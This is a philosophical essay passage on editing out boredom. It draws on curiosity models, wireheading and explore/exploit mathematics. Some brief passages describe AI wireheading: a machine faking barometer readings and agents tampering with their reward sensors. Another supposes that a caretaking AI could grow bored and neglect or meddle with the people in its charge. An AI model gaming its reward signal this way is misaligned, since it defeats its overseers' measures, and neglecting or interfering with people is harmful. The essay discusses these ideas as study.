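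One of Jurvetson's two objections on steve.blog is that editing the mind will come too late to matter. He thinks understanding the brain well enough to improve its core functions is much harder than building an AI of comparable complexity, so people will have to find meaning alongside advanced AI long before anyone can edit out their boredom. If so, *Deep Utopia* is a poor guide to the next few decades. But this objection is only about timing, and it doesn't settle what people should do if they can ever adjust their boredom.

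His other objection is to the forecast itself, which he calls patently false. New ideas combine old ones, so he thinks the supply has no upper limit. He says possible pairings grow exponentially, which isn't quite right, because a hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs and two hundred make only 19,900. But the total number of combinations of all sizes does double with each new idea. He adds that no shortcut can predict some processes, including evolution and culture, so the only way to find out what they produce is to let them run. Bostrom partly agrees. He thinks people who study the world's changing patterns, and not just its timeless laws, have better prospects of never running out of material, though other minds would find those patterns much faster.

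A vast number of combinations doesn't guarantee that many are worth having. Mitchell Porter made this point on a transhumanist mailing list in 1997. There are infinitely many numbers, and so infinitely many facts about them, but only finitely many of those facts might be interesting. Or the interesting ones might become so hard to reach that the occasional surprise would no longer make up for aeons of dull work.

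### Changing what counts as boring

Bostrom (1997) replied in *Infinite boredom?* that facts aren't interesting in themselves, only to somebody. He guessed that the feeling of interest comes from a fairly small region of the brain, and that particular things trigger it only because this helped our ancestors on the African savanna. Engineers could replace the trigger with any other, including one that made every idea highly interesting. He expected future beings to set their curiosity at whatever level best served their other goals, and to turn on pleasure directly if they wanted it.

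On this view Porter's shortage is easy to cure, since the designer decides what counts as interesting. It also leaves little room for the objective interestingness whose decline Bostrom later forecast. But a mind that found every idea equally fascinating would have no reason to pick up one book rather than another. A useful trigger has to be selective, and it is difficult to decide what it should respond to.

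The computer scientist Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes that interest should depend on learning. He had worked on the idea since 1990 as a way to make artificial agents curious, and he thinks it explains much of human curiosity too. An observer keeps a record of everything it has experienced and tries to store the record in fewer bits, the yes-or-no units of information. Any regularity helps. Someone who has noticed that the sun rises every day can store one rule instead of thousands of separate sunrises. Schmidhuber calls data subjectively beautiful when the observer can describe it briefly, and interesting while the description is still getting shorter. In his notation, the interestingness of data *D* to an observer *O* at time *t* is proportional to the rate at which its beauty *B* increases:

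I(D, O(t)) ∼ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

In practice, the observer gets a reward each time it improves:

reward = C(old method, record so far) − C(new method, record so far)

Here C is the number of bits needed to store the record. Both methods have to be tested on the same record. Otherwise, a musician who had just heard a new piece would seem to have gone backwards, because she now had more to store. With some invented numbers, the cellist's rewards might look like this:

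| Experience | Bits with the old method | Bits with the new method | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suite, in her first month | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| The suite, after ten years | 605 | 600 | 5 |
| The suite, hundred-thousandth time | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| A dark, silent room | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Pure white noise | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

A dark room is boring to an agent that already knows everything about it. White noise is always new in the ordinary sense, but it is boring too because it contains no pattern to find. An agent that simply preferred the unexpected would listen to it forever. Schmidhuber adds that his agents would also lose interest in things that are too hard to learn if they could learn something else more easily. None of this requires a bad feeling, because the agent moves on when its reward drops to zero and it expects more elsewhere.

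The measure also limits how much interest the suite can provide. Each reward is the difference between one length and the next, so the total is the first length minus the last. The cellist has gained 400 bits of reward by shortening her description from 1,000 bits to 600, and even an immortal could never gain more than 1,000. But she can't be sure that 600 is the shortest possible, because there is no general method for finding the shortest description of something. Her boredom with the suite is therefore always a judgement that more study probably won't shorten her description.

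The formula also closes a loophole in Yudkowsky's definition of novelty, which seemed to let the cellist forget the suite and enjoy learning it again. If forgetting takes her from 600 bits back to 1,000, the formula subtracts 400, and relearning only adds the 400 back. The loophole reopens if the engineers switch off the measure while she forgets, or delete the record itself.

The kaleidoscope does badly by the same standard, because once a person knows the rules, she can store any new pattern as the rules plus a few settings. Jurvetson's unpredictable processes seem to do no better, because a short program can produce them, even if it takes a long time to run. Schmidhuber has a second version of the measure that adds the logarithm of the program's running time to its length, so making the program twice as fast counts as much as saving one bit. Under that version, a person who knew all the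 rules could still be rewarded for finding faster ways to work out their consequences.

A mind built on Schmidhuber's measure might have little need for the exemption from boredom that Yudkowsky suggested for minds that can watch themselves think, unless it couldn't stop watching. Watching the same mental routine for the millionth time would bring it no reward, so it would stop watching. It would keep thinking because thinking is how it gets rewards from everything else.

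Retuning boredom in this way could still lead a mind to give up pleasure for learning. Schmidhuber separates learning from other rewards, such as the comfort of a hot bath, and suggests that an agent could add the two. The engineers then have to decide how much pleasure a saved bit should count for. Suppose the suite gives the cellist 6 units of pleasure and teaches her nothing, while a sonata gives her 4 and saves 20 bits each time she plays it. If a bit counts for more than a tenth of a unit of pleasure, she switches to the sonata, which she enjoys less, and a hedonist will say that the edit has made her life worse.

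People who want to preserve the drive for novelty may think the measure rewards the wrong things. A thousand trivial card games that save 10 bits each count for as much as one discovery that saves 10,000, so a retuned mind might spend eternity on card games. Schmidhuber also deliberately leaves out the appeal of a song that someone loves because it was playing during their first kiss. And a woman who has been married for sixty years may have very little left to learn about her husband, so she would be bored at his bedside if learning were all that held her interest.

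## Whether removing boredom is wireheading

Critics of the dial often call it wireheading. According to *What is wireheading*, some of the rats with electrodes in their brains kept pressing the button until they died of hunger or thirst. The cellist isn't much like them, since she eats, sees her friends and plays Bach to audiences. But her satisfaction might still have stopped tracking what it is supposed to track, depending on what that is.

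### Three ways to quiet a thermostat

Suppose a room is at 15 degrees and its thermostat is set to 20. The heating will switch off if someone holds a match under the sensor, if someone turns the setting down to 15, or if the room warms to 20. Only holding the match is wireheading, because it falsifies the signal and leaves the goal unchanged. Turning the setting down changes the goal, and warming the room meets it.

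The distinction is less clear once other people are involved. A landlord who turns the thermostat down changes its target but not how warm the tenants want to be. The tenants can no longer take a silent boiler as a sign that their room is warm. The same problem can arise within one person who relies on a single feeling to keep track of several goals.

*Defining AI wireheading* says that an agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure a goal instead of moving towards the goal. The post gives the example of a machine tasked with raising air pressure. If the machine builds small domes over the world's barometers and pumps in air, it is wireheading. If it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, it actually raises the pressure, and the post treats this as a different kind of failure. Similarly, an edit to the cellist could be a dreadful mistake without being wireheading.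 The post adds that wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder", because someone who wanted only high readings would be satisfied with the domes.

*Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses the word more narrowly, for tampering with the reward signal itself, as some dopamine drugs do. It has separate names for fooling the senses and for changing what earns a reward. It also warns that changing what earns a reward is not the same as changing a terminal goal. For example, a person can still value her marriage during a year when it gives her no pleasure.

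### What each edit does

Removing only the bad feeling of boredom removes a warning. Trudel and colleagues treat boredom as one of several possible signs that a mind has strayed from its best level of engagement, along with mistakes, a sense of effort and changes in arousal. The edited cellist would therefore still have some evidence, such as wrong notes. If she remembers that the feeling is gone and listens for wrong notes, she is not deceived. But if she takes the absence of boredom as proof that the suite still engages her, the edit has given her a false signal. She would also lose some foresight, since people learn from boredom which situations to avoid.

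Removing habituation is more complicated, because two different things can fade. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) explains emotional habituation by expectation. After enough repetition a person fully expects the reward, so it moves her less. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, develop a similar idea mathematically. They equate an agent's pleasure with the reward it gets, and its happiness with how much better things go than it expected:

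happiness = reward + γ × (estimated value of the future afterwards) − (estimated value beforehand)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The paper proves that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero.

Suppose the suite gives the cellist 10 units of reward when she expected 6. If we ignore the future, her happiness is +4. Once she has learned to expect 10, it is 0, even if the music sounds as lovely as ever. An engineer who keeps her reward at 10 stops her pleasure from fading without falsifying anything. To preserve the +4 as well, the engineer must hold her expectation at 6 forever, which makes her wrong about the suite every time she plays it. Daswani and Leike consider an agent whose estimates all stay fixed below anything it could receive. It would always be happy, but it wouldn't do anything sensible, presumably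 because it could never learn that one option was better than another.

It isn't clear which of these the cellist would be asking for. Daswani and Leike tested their definition on data from 18,420 people who gambled for points in a phone game and reported how happy they were. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the reports, and a model that equated happiness with accumulated reward did about as well, at 0.59. They call this inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, which made the two measures hard to tell apart.

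If novelty is one of the cellist's terminal values, removing her preference for it changes a goal. That isn't wireheading, because she stops wanting new music rather than falsely believing she has found it, but she may still have good reason to refuse. Reducing Suffering's *How likely is wireheading* suggests that intelligent agents may decline to fake their rewards because they would judge the result by their current beliefs and values. The same reasoning applies to a change of goal, since a cellist who loves discovery can foresee that her edited self will discover less, and she judges that prospect by her current values. If she wants novelty only because it leads her to better music, the edit leaves her goal unchanged but removes one way of reaching it.

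Retuning boredom may or may not be wireheading, depending on why she wants engagement. If the level of engagement she wants is simply a desire, as Elpidorou holds, then widening the acceptable range changes a goal. But if she wants engagement because she wants to be learning, and relies on boredom to alert her when she has stopped, then widening the range is wireheading, because it suppresses the alert without getting her to learn again. Tying boredom's trigger more closely to learning would make the alert more accurate.

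None of these edits brings anyone to a stable optimum. But if the cellist were already at one, her boredom would falsely signal a need for change, and removing it would correct the error. Supporters of removal have this case in mind, and their argument depends on her really being at a stable optimum.

### Position and feeling

*Against Against Boredom*, which answers *Utopic Nightmares*, uses a small model to explain what is wrong with editing boredom out. An agent estimates how many future states it could reach from where it is. This number, V, measures how good its position is, and the agent acts to make it as large as possible. What the agent feels at each step, R, is the change in V plus a constant:

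R(t) = V(t) − V(t − 1) + c

The post suggests that evolution gave humans a strongly negative c, since people suffer when nothing improves. With c at −1 and then at +1, the feelings come out as follows:

| Change in V at each step | Feeling if c = −1 | Feeling if c = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1 | +3 |
| 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| −2 | −3 | −1 |

An agent with c at −1 feels +1 while V is rising by 2 a step. When V levels off, it feels −1, which is the model's version of boredom. If an engineer then resets c to +1, the agent feels +1 forever, though V does not change. The objection in the post is that this improves the agent's perception without improving its situation.

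That is true, but R still tracks changes in V as closely as before. With either constant, a rise of 2 feels two units better than no rise. The reset changes the point at which feeling turns from bad to good. With c at −1, the agent has to gain more than 1 a step to feel good, and with c at +1 it feels good unless it is losing 1 a step or more. An agent with c at +1 that loses half a unit at every step will therefore feel good the whole time, even though it is 50 units worse off after a hundred steps. This is a much better example of wireheading than the agent whose V has levelled off. Someone who objects only to the misery of boredom could set c to 0, so that standing still feels neutral and every loss still feels bad.

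The constant may also affect what the agent does. As with gradients of bliss, adding it doesn't change which actions are best, but an agent that is still learning hasn't yet found them. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, found that subtracting a constant from a learning program's rewards makes it explore, while adding one makes it favor actions it has already tried. This happens because the program's initial estimate of every action's value is about zero.

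Suppose the cellist starts the same way. With c at −1, the suite has levelled off and brings her −1. She still guesses that an unplayed sonata is worth 0, so she tries it. With c at +1, the suite brings her +1, so the sonata looks worse and she never finds out what it is like. In that case the edit also keeps V from rising. The engineers could avoid this by raising her guesses about untried pieces by the same two units.

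One commenter on the post reversed its argument, saying that boredom itself makes us put R ahead of V, because people accept temporary setbacks to enjoy the climb back up. But suppose V drops from 10 to 4 and then climbs back by 2 a step. With c at −1, the agent feels −7 and then +1 three times, for a total of −4, the same as sitting still for four steps. The detour appeals only to an agent that enjoys the climb and forgets the fall. A few people may be like that, such as those who pick quarrels so they can make up.

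### What V stands for

The number of futures a person can reach is an odd measure of her well-being. Someone who commits herself to one marriage and one instrument gives up many possible futures and may be much better off for it. The post's author says the theory isn't exactly what they believe, but the theory's conclusion about boredom depends heavily on what V measures.

A hedonist takes the feeling as the goal. On this view, resetting c from −1 to +1 makes the agent two units better off at every step. The change doesn't falsify the reading, because the feeling is both the reading and what it measures. A hedonist would therefore reject the post's objection that removing boredom "optimizes for our feelings and not our well being", since hedonism treats the two as the same.

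Even a hedonist can call some dials wireheading, though. Wanting usually leads people towards things they will enjoy, but a dial might make the cellist desperate to keep playing without giving her any pleasure, much as Heath's electrodes seem to have done to some of his patients.

People who aren't hedonists can treat feelings as evidence about how their lives are going. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) observe that an agent built to maximise its reward has an incentive to tamper with its reward sensor. They propose an agent that uses the reward signal to learn what is valuable, with a constraint on its actions that removes this incentive. If the cellist treats her boredom as evidence, she has little reason to want less of it for its own sake.

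Fading satisfaction may protect a mind against wireheading. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks what would stop agents that choose their own goals from entering "perpetual bliss", in which everything is rewarding. Natural selection is part of the answer, since a creature that enjoyed falling off cliffs would soon die. Gershman also suggests that such agents should value outcomes that are better than they expected. If the cellist worked like this and made every piece worth 10 units to herself, she would soon expect 10 and get nothing from any of them. So an edit that stopped satisfaction from fading could make her easier to wirehead later, even if it falsified nothing itself.

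The protection is only partial. In a second version of the proposal, the agent also keeps a fraction, α, of the ordinary value of what it gets. With α at 0.2, the cellist would still get 2 units per piece forever by making everything worth 10. Gershman thinks people may vary in α, and therefore in how prone they are to this kind of self-deception.

### Would a happy mind get stuck?

Many people who say "wireheading" have the rat's way of life in mind more than false signals. In *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, Pearce replies that lasting happiness needn't leave anyone in a "wirehead rut". He again points to dopamine. Even crude drugs that boost it tend to increase exploration and novelty-seeking, so he expects the future to be more diverse.

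He limits this claim to naturalistic settings, and his own account of laboratory animals shows why. Rats and monkeys with unlimited heroin still eat and sleep. With unlimited cocaine, which raises dopamine, they do almost nothing but press the lever, and die within a month. People can also get stuck outside the laboratory. In *Wireheading Done Right*, Gómez-Emilsson (2016) is sympathetic to permanent happiness but reports that people on methamphetamine binges often repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours. The drug seems to reinforce whatever they are doing.

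Gómez-Emilsson's remedy is to make each kind of euphoria wear off and another replace it. Two imaginary wireheads, Link and Leona, are intensely motivated in the morning, wildly creative in the afternoon and deeply relaxed at night. Like Peer's timer, this gets people to move on without making them miserable first. Whether they learn anything depends on how they spend their afternoons, though Gómez-Emilsson wants them to keep learning.

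If Pearce is right about dopamine, he has a good answer to the fear that happy people would stop exploring, but not to the charge that their feelings would be false. An explorer could still have false feelings if she were thrilled by every new planet she visited, including those that were slowly poisoning her. Nor does a lack of exploration show that feelings are false, since a monk who has sat in one room for forty years may be content because he has exactly what he wants.

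### The experience machine

The dial also differs from the best-known thought experiment about false happiness. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines a person floating in a tank while electrodes make her believe, falsely, that she is writing a great novel. The cellist really does play the suite, and everything she believes about it may be true, so she can keep much of the contact with reality that Nozick cares about. But he later counted exploring reality as part of that contact, and wanted important emotions to fit the facts, so she would still lose something under some edits. People's refusals to use the machine don't settle much either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 per cent of participants in one study were averse to plugging in, but about a third of those who refused had ignored some of the stipulations, for instance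 by worrying that the machine would break down.

### When the charge holds

Using the dial is wireheading if the cellist values something besides how she feels, relies on boredom to notice when she is losing it, and has no other sign that she trusts as much. Suppose she wants to keep growing as a musician, and the dial makes her feel as engaged by the hundred-thousandth performance as she did when she was improving. That is wireheading, even though she plays beautifully. It wouldn't be wireheading if she wanted only to enjoy herself, or if she knew that feeling engaged no longer meant she was improving and asked a colleague to tell her when she had stopped. If the dial took away her wish to improve, the charge of wireheading wouldn't apply, because her feelings would then be accurate. The objection would have to be that she used to want something better.

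## Whether a mind at its best state still needs to explore

Someone who sees no value in novelty for its own sake might still want to keep boredom as a tool for finding something better. The cellist may be wrong to think that nothing could please her more than the suite, and if she never tires of it, she may never find out. The strength of this reason for refusing the dial depends on how much searching is worth doing.

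Exploration means trying options of unknown worth, and exploitation means repeating the best option found so far. If she spends an evening on an unknown sonata instead of the suite, the evening will probably be worse. But if the sonata turns out to be better, she can play it every evening after that. Exploring is therefore most worthwhile when she has many evenings left.

### How long to keep looking

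In the late 1970s Ralph Leighton, a friend of the physicist Richard Feynman, was deciding in a Thai restaurant whether to order his usual ginger chicken or try something that might be better. Feynman turned the choice into a mathematical problem and solved it, but he never published the solution. Nobody could make sense of his notes until Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026) deciphered them and proved his solution correct in *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*.

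Suppose each new activity has a fixed worth, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and trying it once reveals that worth. The best activity the cellist has found so far is worth *b*, and she can repeat it whenever she likes. She has *T* periods left, including this one. If she repeats that activity until the end, she gets a total of *T* × *b*.

If she tries one new activity first, she can expect 0.5 from the trial itself. The new activity beats *b* with probability 1 − *b*. When it does, it lies on average halfway between *b* and 1, so it is better by (1 − *b*)/2. Multiplying the two gives an expected improvement of (1 − *b*)²/2 in each of the *T* − 1 periods that follow. Her expected total is then:

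0.5 + (T − 1) × [b + (1 − b)²/2]

This is more than *T* × *b* whenever:

(T − 1)(1 − b)²/2 > b − 0.5

The left side is what she expects to gain later, and the right side is what she expects to give up now. The two are equal when *b* = √T/(√T + 1), which is Feynman's answer. She should explore until her favourite is at least that good.

| Periods left | Stop when the best is worth | Average number of trials |
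|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

A being that lives for a million periods explores for about a thousand of them and repeats its favourite for the rest. A lucky one might stop much sooner, but about one in twenty would need more than 3,000 trials.

The calculation covers only the next trial, but including later ones wouldn't change the answer. Her favourite never gets worse and her remaining time only shrinks, so if one more trial isn't worth it now, it won't be later. Saving some trials for old age wouldn't help either. Gottlieb points out in *Feynman's restaurant problem* that, in a similar puzzle, any mixture of new dishes and old favourites does at least as well if all the new dishes come first, because the diner can then choose each repeat from everything they have tried.

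A restless being, by contrast, tries something new in one period out of ten for as long as it lives. Over a million periods it makes about 100,000 trials and loses about half a unit on nearly all of them, or some 50,000 units in total. The extra searching can improve on a favourite worth 0.999 by less than 1,000 units over the same time. So if worths are fixed and have a known ceiling, a being that never stops exploring loses far more than it gains.

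### Yudkowsky and Tyler

Yudkowsky expects any efficient agent without a taste for novelty to stop exploring. He imagines a machine that wants only to make paperclips and at first works hard to find better methods. As the improvements get smaller, it puts less effort into looking for them, until almost all its resources go into making paperclips by the best method it knows. It doesn't need to feel bored at any stage, and it ends up with little reason to explore.

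*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a superintelligence that cares only about eating tasty cheesecake and can't tell which recipe is tastiest without trying them. It controls a billion galaxies and spends its first million years using up one of them, never eating quite the same cheesecake twice. It then turns all the others into the winning recipe. Spending so small a share on exploration is not absurd, since a being in Feynman's problem with a billion billion periods to live would spend a billionth of its life exploring.

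If Anyone Builds It argues that a calculating mind could find things a curious one would stumble on, such as treasure under an oddly coloured patch of soil. It could notice how often idle poking around had proved useful in the past, and plan to do some of it. It would look at odd soil when looking took little effort. To decide, it would estimate the value of information, the technical term for how much better its later choices would be if it knew what was there.

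Tim Tyler, a commenter on LessWrong, replied to Yudkowsky that boredom is a universal instrumental value. He argued that systems that pursue goals often get stuck doing the same thing, and that any agent that has to do science or build spaceships will need a tendency to move on. Human boredom is a rough version of that tendency. Nobody would have to build it into a machine as a basic value, because the machine would acquire it while pursuing its other goals. In Tyler's view, the paperclip machine stops exploring only because Yudkowsky chose a case in which nothing is left to find.

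That last point is mistaken, at least about Feynman's problem. When the cellist stops at 0.999, endless activities remain untried, and one in a thousand of them is better than her favourite. She stops because none can be better by more than 0.001. Tyler also gives an example that supports Yudkowsky's side. He says a gold-mining agent won't get bored with digging holes, though it will get bored with unprofitable research. Yudkowsky is worried about just such an agent, which digs contentedly for ever and drops its research when it stops being profitable.

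But Tyler is right about the early part of the search. For its first thousand or so periods, the being with a million behaves as if bored with everything it has met. *varieties of doom*, a long LessWrong essay, supports him with an argument about AI. Programs that predict the next word from the previous ones tend to get caught in loops, since each repetition makes another more likely. The essay concludes that working AI agents will almost certainly need something to break loops, and puts the chance that they will have a kind of boredom worth valuing at about 90 per cent. But preventing loops is a modest achievement, since, as one reader pointed out, a machine that never gets stuck in a loop could still care only about making paperclips.

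Much of the dispute is about what "boredom" means. Tyler uses it for whatever keeps an agent from sampling the same place too often, while Yudkowsky means the drive for novelty. An efficient agent would avoid oversampling while that was useful, but nothing in the mathematics would give it a drive for novelty. It would also ignore some urges that people find hard to resist. Another commenter mentioned professional poker players, who may do best to keep the same strategy through a year-long losing streak, however sick of it they are.

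People handle short versions of Feynman's problem fairly well. Christian and colleagues asked 2,520 people to choose restaurants in an imaginary town for 7, 14 or 28 nights. The participants became less choosy as the nights ran out, and their scores came close to the best possible. On the first few nights, they explored more than a simple rule would predict. Each restaurant had a fixed quality, so nobody could get tired of the food, and the experiment shows how people search when boredom has little influence.

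### When the search should go on

The contented being can stop early because nothing is worth more than 1. Christian and colleagues also solved the problem for worths with no upper limit. In their exponential case the average worth is 1, and about one activity in 22,000 is worth more than 10. In their power-law case the average is 2, and one activity in 100 is worth more than 10. Their stopping points imply very different lives for a being with a million periods:

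| Spread of worths | Stop when the best is worth | Average share of life spent exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Even, from 0 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.1% |
| Exponential, no ceiling | 11.5 | 8% |
| Power law, no ceiling | 1,001 | 40% |

A longer life widens the gap. With a trillion periods, the first being explores for a millionth of its life and the second for about 4 per cent, but the third still explores for 40 per cent, because its prospects of finding something far better grow as fast as the time it has to use what it finds.

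Whether a contented mind still needs to explore depends largely on whether the good things in life have a limit. Epicurus thought pleasure has one, and a hedonist who agrees with him can let a contented mind stop exploring early. Pearce thinks pleasure has no limit, which gives him a practical reason to keep people searching. How long they should search depends on how rare the great pleasures are, and he can't know that in advance.

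What something is worth can also change. A friend moves away, or the only hall with the right acoustics burns down. Chakrabarti, Kumar and colleagues studied this problem in *Mortal Multi-Armed Bandits* (2008) for online advertisements, which stop running after a while. If favourites last *L* periods on average and worths are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their formula implies that the best policy spends 1/√L of all periods on new things, for ever. This share is one period in a thousand if favourites last a million periods, and one in ten if they last a hundred. A being whose favourites last a hundred periods does best if it is about as restless as the being that wasted 50,000 units.

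In other cases the activity stays the same but becomes less rewarding with use. Kim, Vojnović and Yun (2022), in *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits*, give viewers' boredom with familiar programmes as an example. They prove that a learner with endless options must keep looking for new ones, since even an excellent choice eventually becomes a poor one. If each use lowers an activity's worth by at most ρ, the unavoidable loss over *T* periods grows like ρ^(1/3) × T, once ρ is large enough to matter. Without any decline, it grows only like √T. Over a million periods, ignoring constant factors, the loss is roughly 100,000 units when ρ is one thousandth and 1,000 units when there is no decline.

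In a simple version without randomness, where each use lowers an activity's worth by a thousandth, the best policy is to try something new about one period in ten and never stop. The cellist's dial could set ρ to zero. Habituation is one of the main reasons she needs new music, so an engineer who removed it would also remove much of that need. Anyone who defends boredom as a means therefore needs a reason to explore that would remain after the same operation.

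Ignorance is a more plausible reason to keep exploring. Unlike Feynman's diner, who knows how good a restaurant can be, the cellist probably doesn't know how good music can be. Suppose her favourite piece is worth almost 1, and she suspects there is a rare kind of piece worth 1.1. If she begins with no idea how rare it is, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next piece is of this kind at 1/(*N* + 2) after *N* failures in a row. She loses about half a unit on each trial, and success would add 0.1 in every later period. With a million periods to live, she should keep looking for about 167,000 of them before giving up.

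If she started out sceptical, believing that only one piece in ten million was of the better kind, the search wouldn't be worth starting. So uncertainty about the ceiling can justify exploring for a sixth of a lifetime or not at all, depending on what she believed beforehand. That makes it hard to prove to a contented being that it has stopped too soon.

Some agents are designed to do without such guesses. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it is sure to eventually act as well as possible in whatever world it is in. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that such an agent must "try everything" infinitely often. Unless its world guarantees near-perfect reward for ever, every possible event, including its own destruction, must eventually either happen to the agent or become impossible for it to bring about. If people had decided to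 give it near-maximal reward for ever, and had designed it to recognise this, it could safely stop exploring. A being at a stable optimum would be in the same position, provided it knew it was at one.

Danger also limits exploration, however long the being has left to live. If worths again range from 0 to 1 and each trial carries a one-in-10,000 chance of death, the being should stop once its favourite is worth at least about 0.986, which takes some 70 trials on average. A longer future makes a good discovery more valuable, but it also makes death a greater loss, and the two effects cancel out.

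### Stuck on a small hill

Feynman's diner can go to any restaurant in town, but people often have to improve by small steps. Suppose the cellist's playing is worth 7 to her, and every slight change to her bowing makes it worse. A different bow hold would lower that to 4 for six months and then raise it to 9. She is at a local optimum, a state better than everything near it but worse than something further away. If she accepts only immediate improvements, she will stay at 7.

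Simulated annealing, a search method, deals with this by sometimes accepting a step down. The probability of accepting a loss is e^(−loss/temperature), where the temperature is a number that the program gradually lowers. At a temperature of 3, the program accepts a drop from 7 to 4 about 37 per cent of the time, and at 0.5 about once in 400 tries. It therefore searches widely at first and later settles on the best region it has found.

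In a LessWrong exchange about editing boredom out, one participant suggested that boredom makes people leave situations that are good but not the best. The advocate of editing replied that people in the far future would understand emotions well enough to recognise when they were at such a local optimum. Someone else objected that the way to recognise one is to move far enough away from it, and said that any other method would be valuable enough to sell.

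This is a good objection if nobody knows what other states are possible, because a state can be better than everything close to it and still be far from the best. But a being that knows the maximum is 1 and that it has reached 0.999 can tell without exploring that it can't do much better. It can also sometimes explore in thought. A cellist with a reliable model of her own arm could work out what the new bow hold would do without trying it for six months.

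The advocate later argued instead that people with complete control over what they sense and feel wouldn't need to search for the best state, because they could make their current state feel better. A hedonist can accept this, as long as the mind's design limits how good it can feel and the person has reached that limit. For everyone else, it is close to falsifying a measurement, because feeling better about a bow hold doesn't improve it.

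The comparison with annealing doesn't support lifelong boredom either. Annealing works because the temperature falls, and a program that stayed hot would keep leaving the best place it had found. If boredom is a kind of heat, the comparison suggests turning it down slowly over a long life. The objector also replied that the landscape changes. The dinosaurs were well adapted until their world changed. A being in a changing world would need to keep some boredom or arrange for someone to warn it of changes.

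### Letting machines search

Both sides in that exchange considered leaving the search for improvements to machines. The advocate of editing expected artificial general intelligence to keep looking for improvements while people enjoyed themselves. Yudkowsky had imagined an alien civilisation that plays the most exciting video game ever found, over and over, while machines without consciousness look for a more exciting one.

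A machine that tests new activities could find better states far more effectively than boredom does. Suppose each test subtracts one ten-thousandth of a unit from the cellist's total while she goes on playing the suite. With a million periods ahead of her, the machine should keep testing until her best option is worth about 0.999986, which takes some 70,000 trials. She falls about 1,000 units short of a perfect life if she does the searching herself, but only about 14 short, with no dull evenings, if a fast enough machine does it.

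But the machine needs accurate estimates of what she would enjoy. If its estimates are typically off by a hundredth, most of the activities it rates above 0.999 will be slightly worse ones that it has overrated. She would have to try some of them herself, or the machine would have to model her so closely that it might be simulating someone who is bored in her place. If the simulation is conscious, it would experience the boredom instead of her.

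She also has to be willing to switch when the machine finds something better. A being that has lost only its taste for novelty will still prefer 9 to 7 and will switch, but one that finds everything perfectly satisfactory may not. Delegation therefore suits someone with gradients of bliss, or someone who has lost only the bad feeling of boredom, much better than someone who can no longer tell good from better.

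One commenter in the argument with Tyler suggested that if every capable agent gets bored, a machine that looks after contented people might get bored with them, and either neglect them or interfere to make its own life more interesting. On Tyler's account, this shouldn't happen as long as the machine's goal is to care for people, just as his gold-miner doesn't tire of gold. A machine with something closer to human boredom would be a less dependable guardian.

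Delegating exploration to an AI answers the objection that contented people would miss better lives because they wouldn't look for them. It doesn't satisfy people who think novelty is valuable in itself, since the AI makes the discoveries and feels nothing about them. The critic who brought up dinosaurs also objected that people in such a world would be to AI what pets are to us. The advocate thought this made the AI too human, and compared it instead to a benevolent god with no desires of its own. That may describe the AI more accurately, but people would still depend on it. If it failed, they might lack the habits needed to notice and start exploring for themselves.

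### Contented and restless rivals

A being that has stopped searching may also have competitors that haven't. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) fears that minds that keep consciousness, play, art and friendship, which he calls eudaemonic agents, would lose to minds that care only about getting ahead if the two had to compete. His argument concerns much more than boredom, but it also applies to minds that differ mainly in how restless they are.

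Bostrom distinguishes two ways a weaker kind of mind could lose. It might die out as its rivals take its resources, or it might survive while its share of everything shrinks. Suppose contented and restless minds start out equal in number, and the contented grow by 1 per cent a year and the restless by 2 per cent. After a thousand years there are about 21,000 times as many contented minds as at the start, yet they make up only one mind in 19,000. Bostrom would still call this a disaster if the successful minds had lives of little value, because they would have used resources that could have supported better lives. The same outcome would be good if the restless minds have richer lives, as Yudkowsky would presumably say they do.

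Restless minds may grow faster than contented ones, though this isn't obvious. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) built simulated agents whose rewards depended partly on their prior expectations and on comparisons with other standards. These agents were less happy than ones that responded only to the reward, but they learned faster. When there is a lot to learn, discontent could well be an advantage, and a contented population might fall behind without noticing.

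In one of Bostrom's scenarios, however, most of the learning is over. The fittest minds do repetitive work without a break, "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". A worker that got bored in such an economy would lose output, like the being that loses 5 per cent by trying something new every tenth period, and minds that never get bored would replace it. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) illustrates the general pattern with Spiegelman's monster, a shortened strand of RNA that outcompeted the strands it came from. As technology loosens the constraints that made a trait necessary, minds that shed the trait can outcompete those that keep it. Boredom would be one candidate.

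Selection could therefore work against restless minds as well as contented ones. It would favour minds that search hard while searching is useful and then stop. Neither the misery of boredom nor a love of discovery that outlasts its usefulness would give a mind an advantage. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that an AI with a basic drive to be curious might choose to replace that drive with a calculation that does the job better. Some exploration would continue in a changing world, but minds that enjoy exploring might not survive.

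Contented minds could perhaps hire machines to compete, as well as search, on their behalf. Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that a free market would protect minds with other interests. More productive rivals might rob them or win over governments, and those rivals would have a head start in claiming unowned resources. Eudaemonic minds might also change their values over time, or have offspring who don't share them. Contented minds have an advantage here, since a being that never wants anything different is unlikely to change its values.

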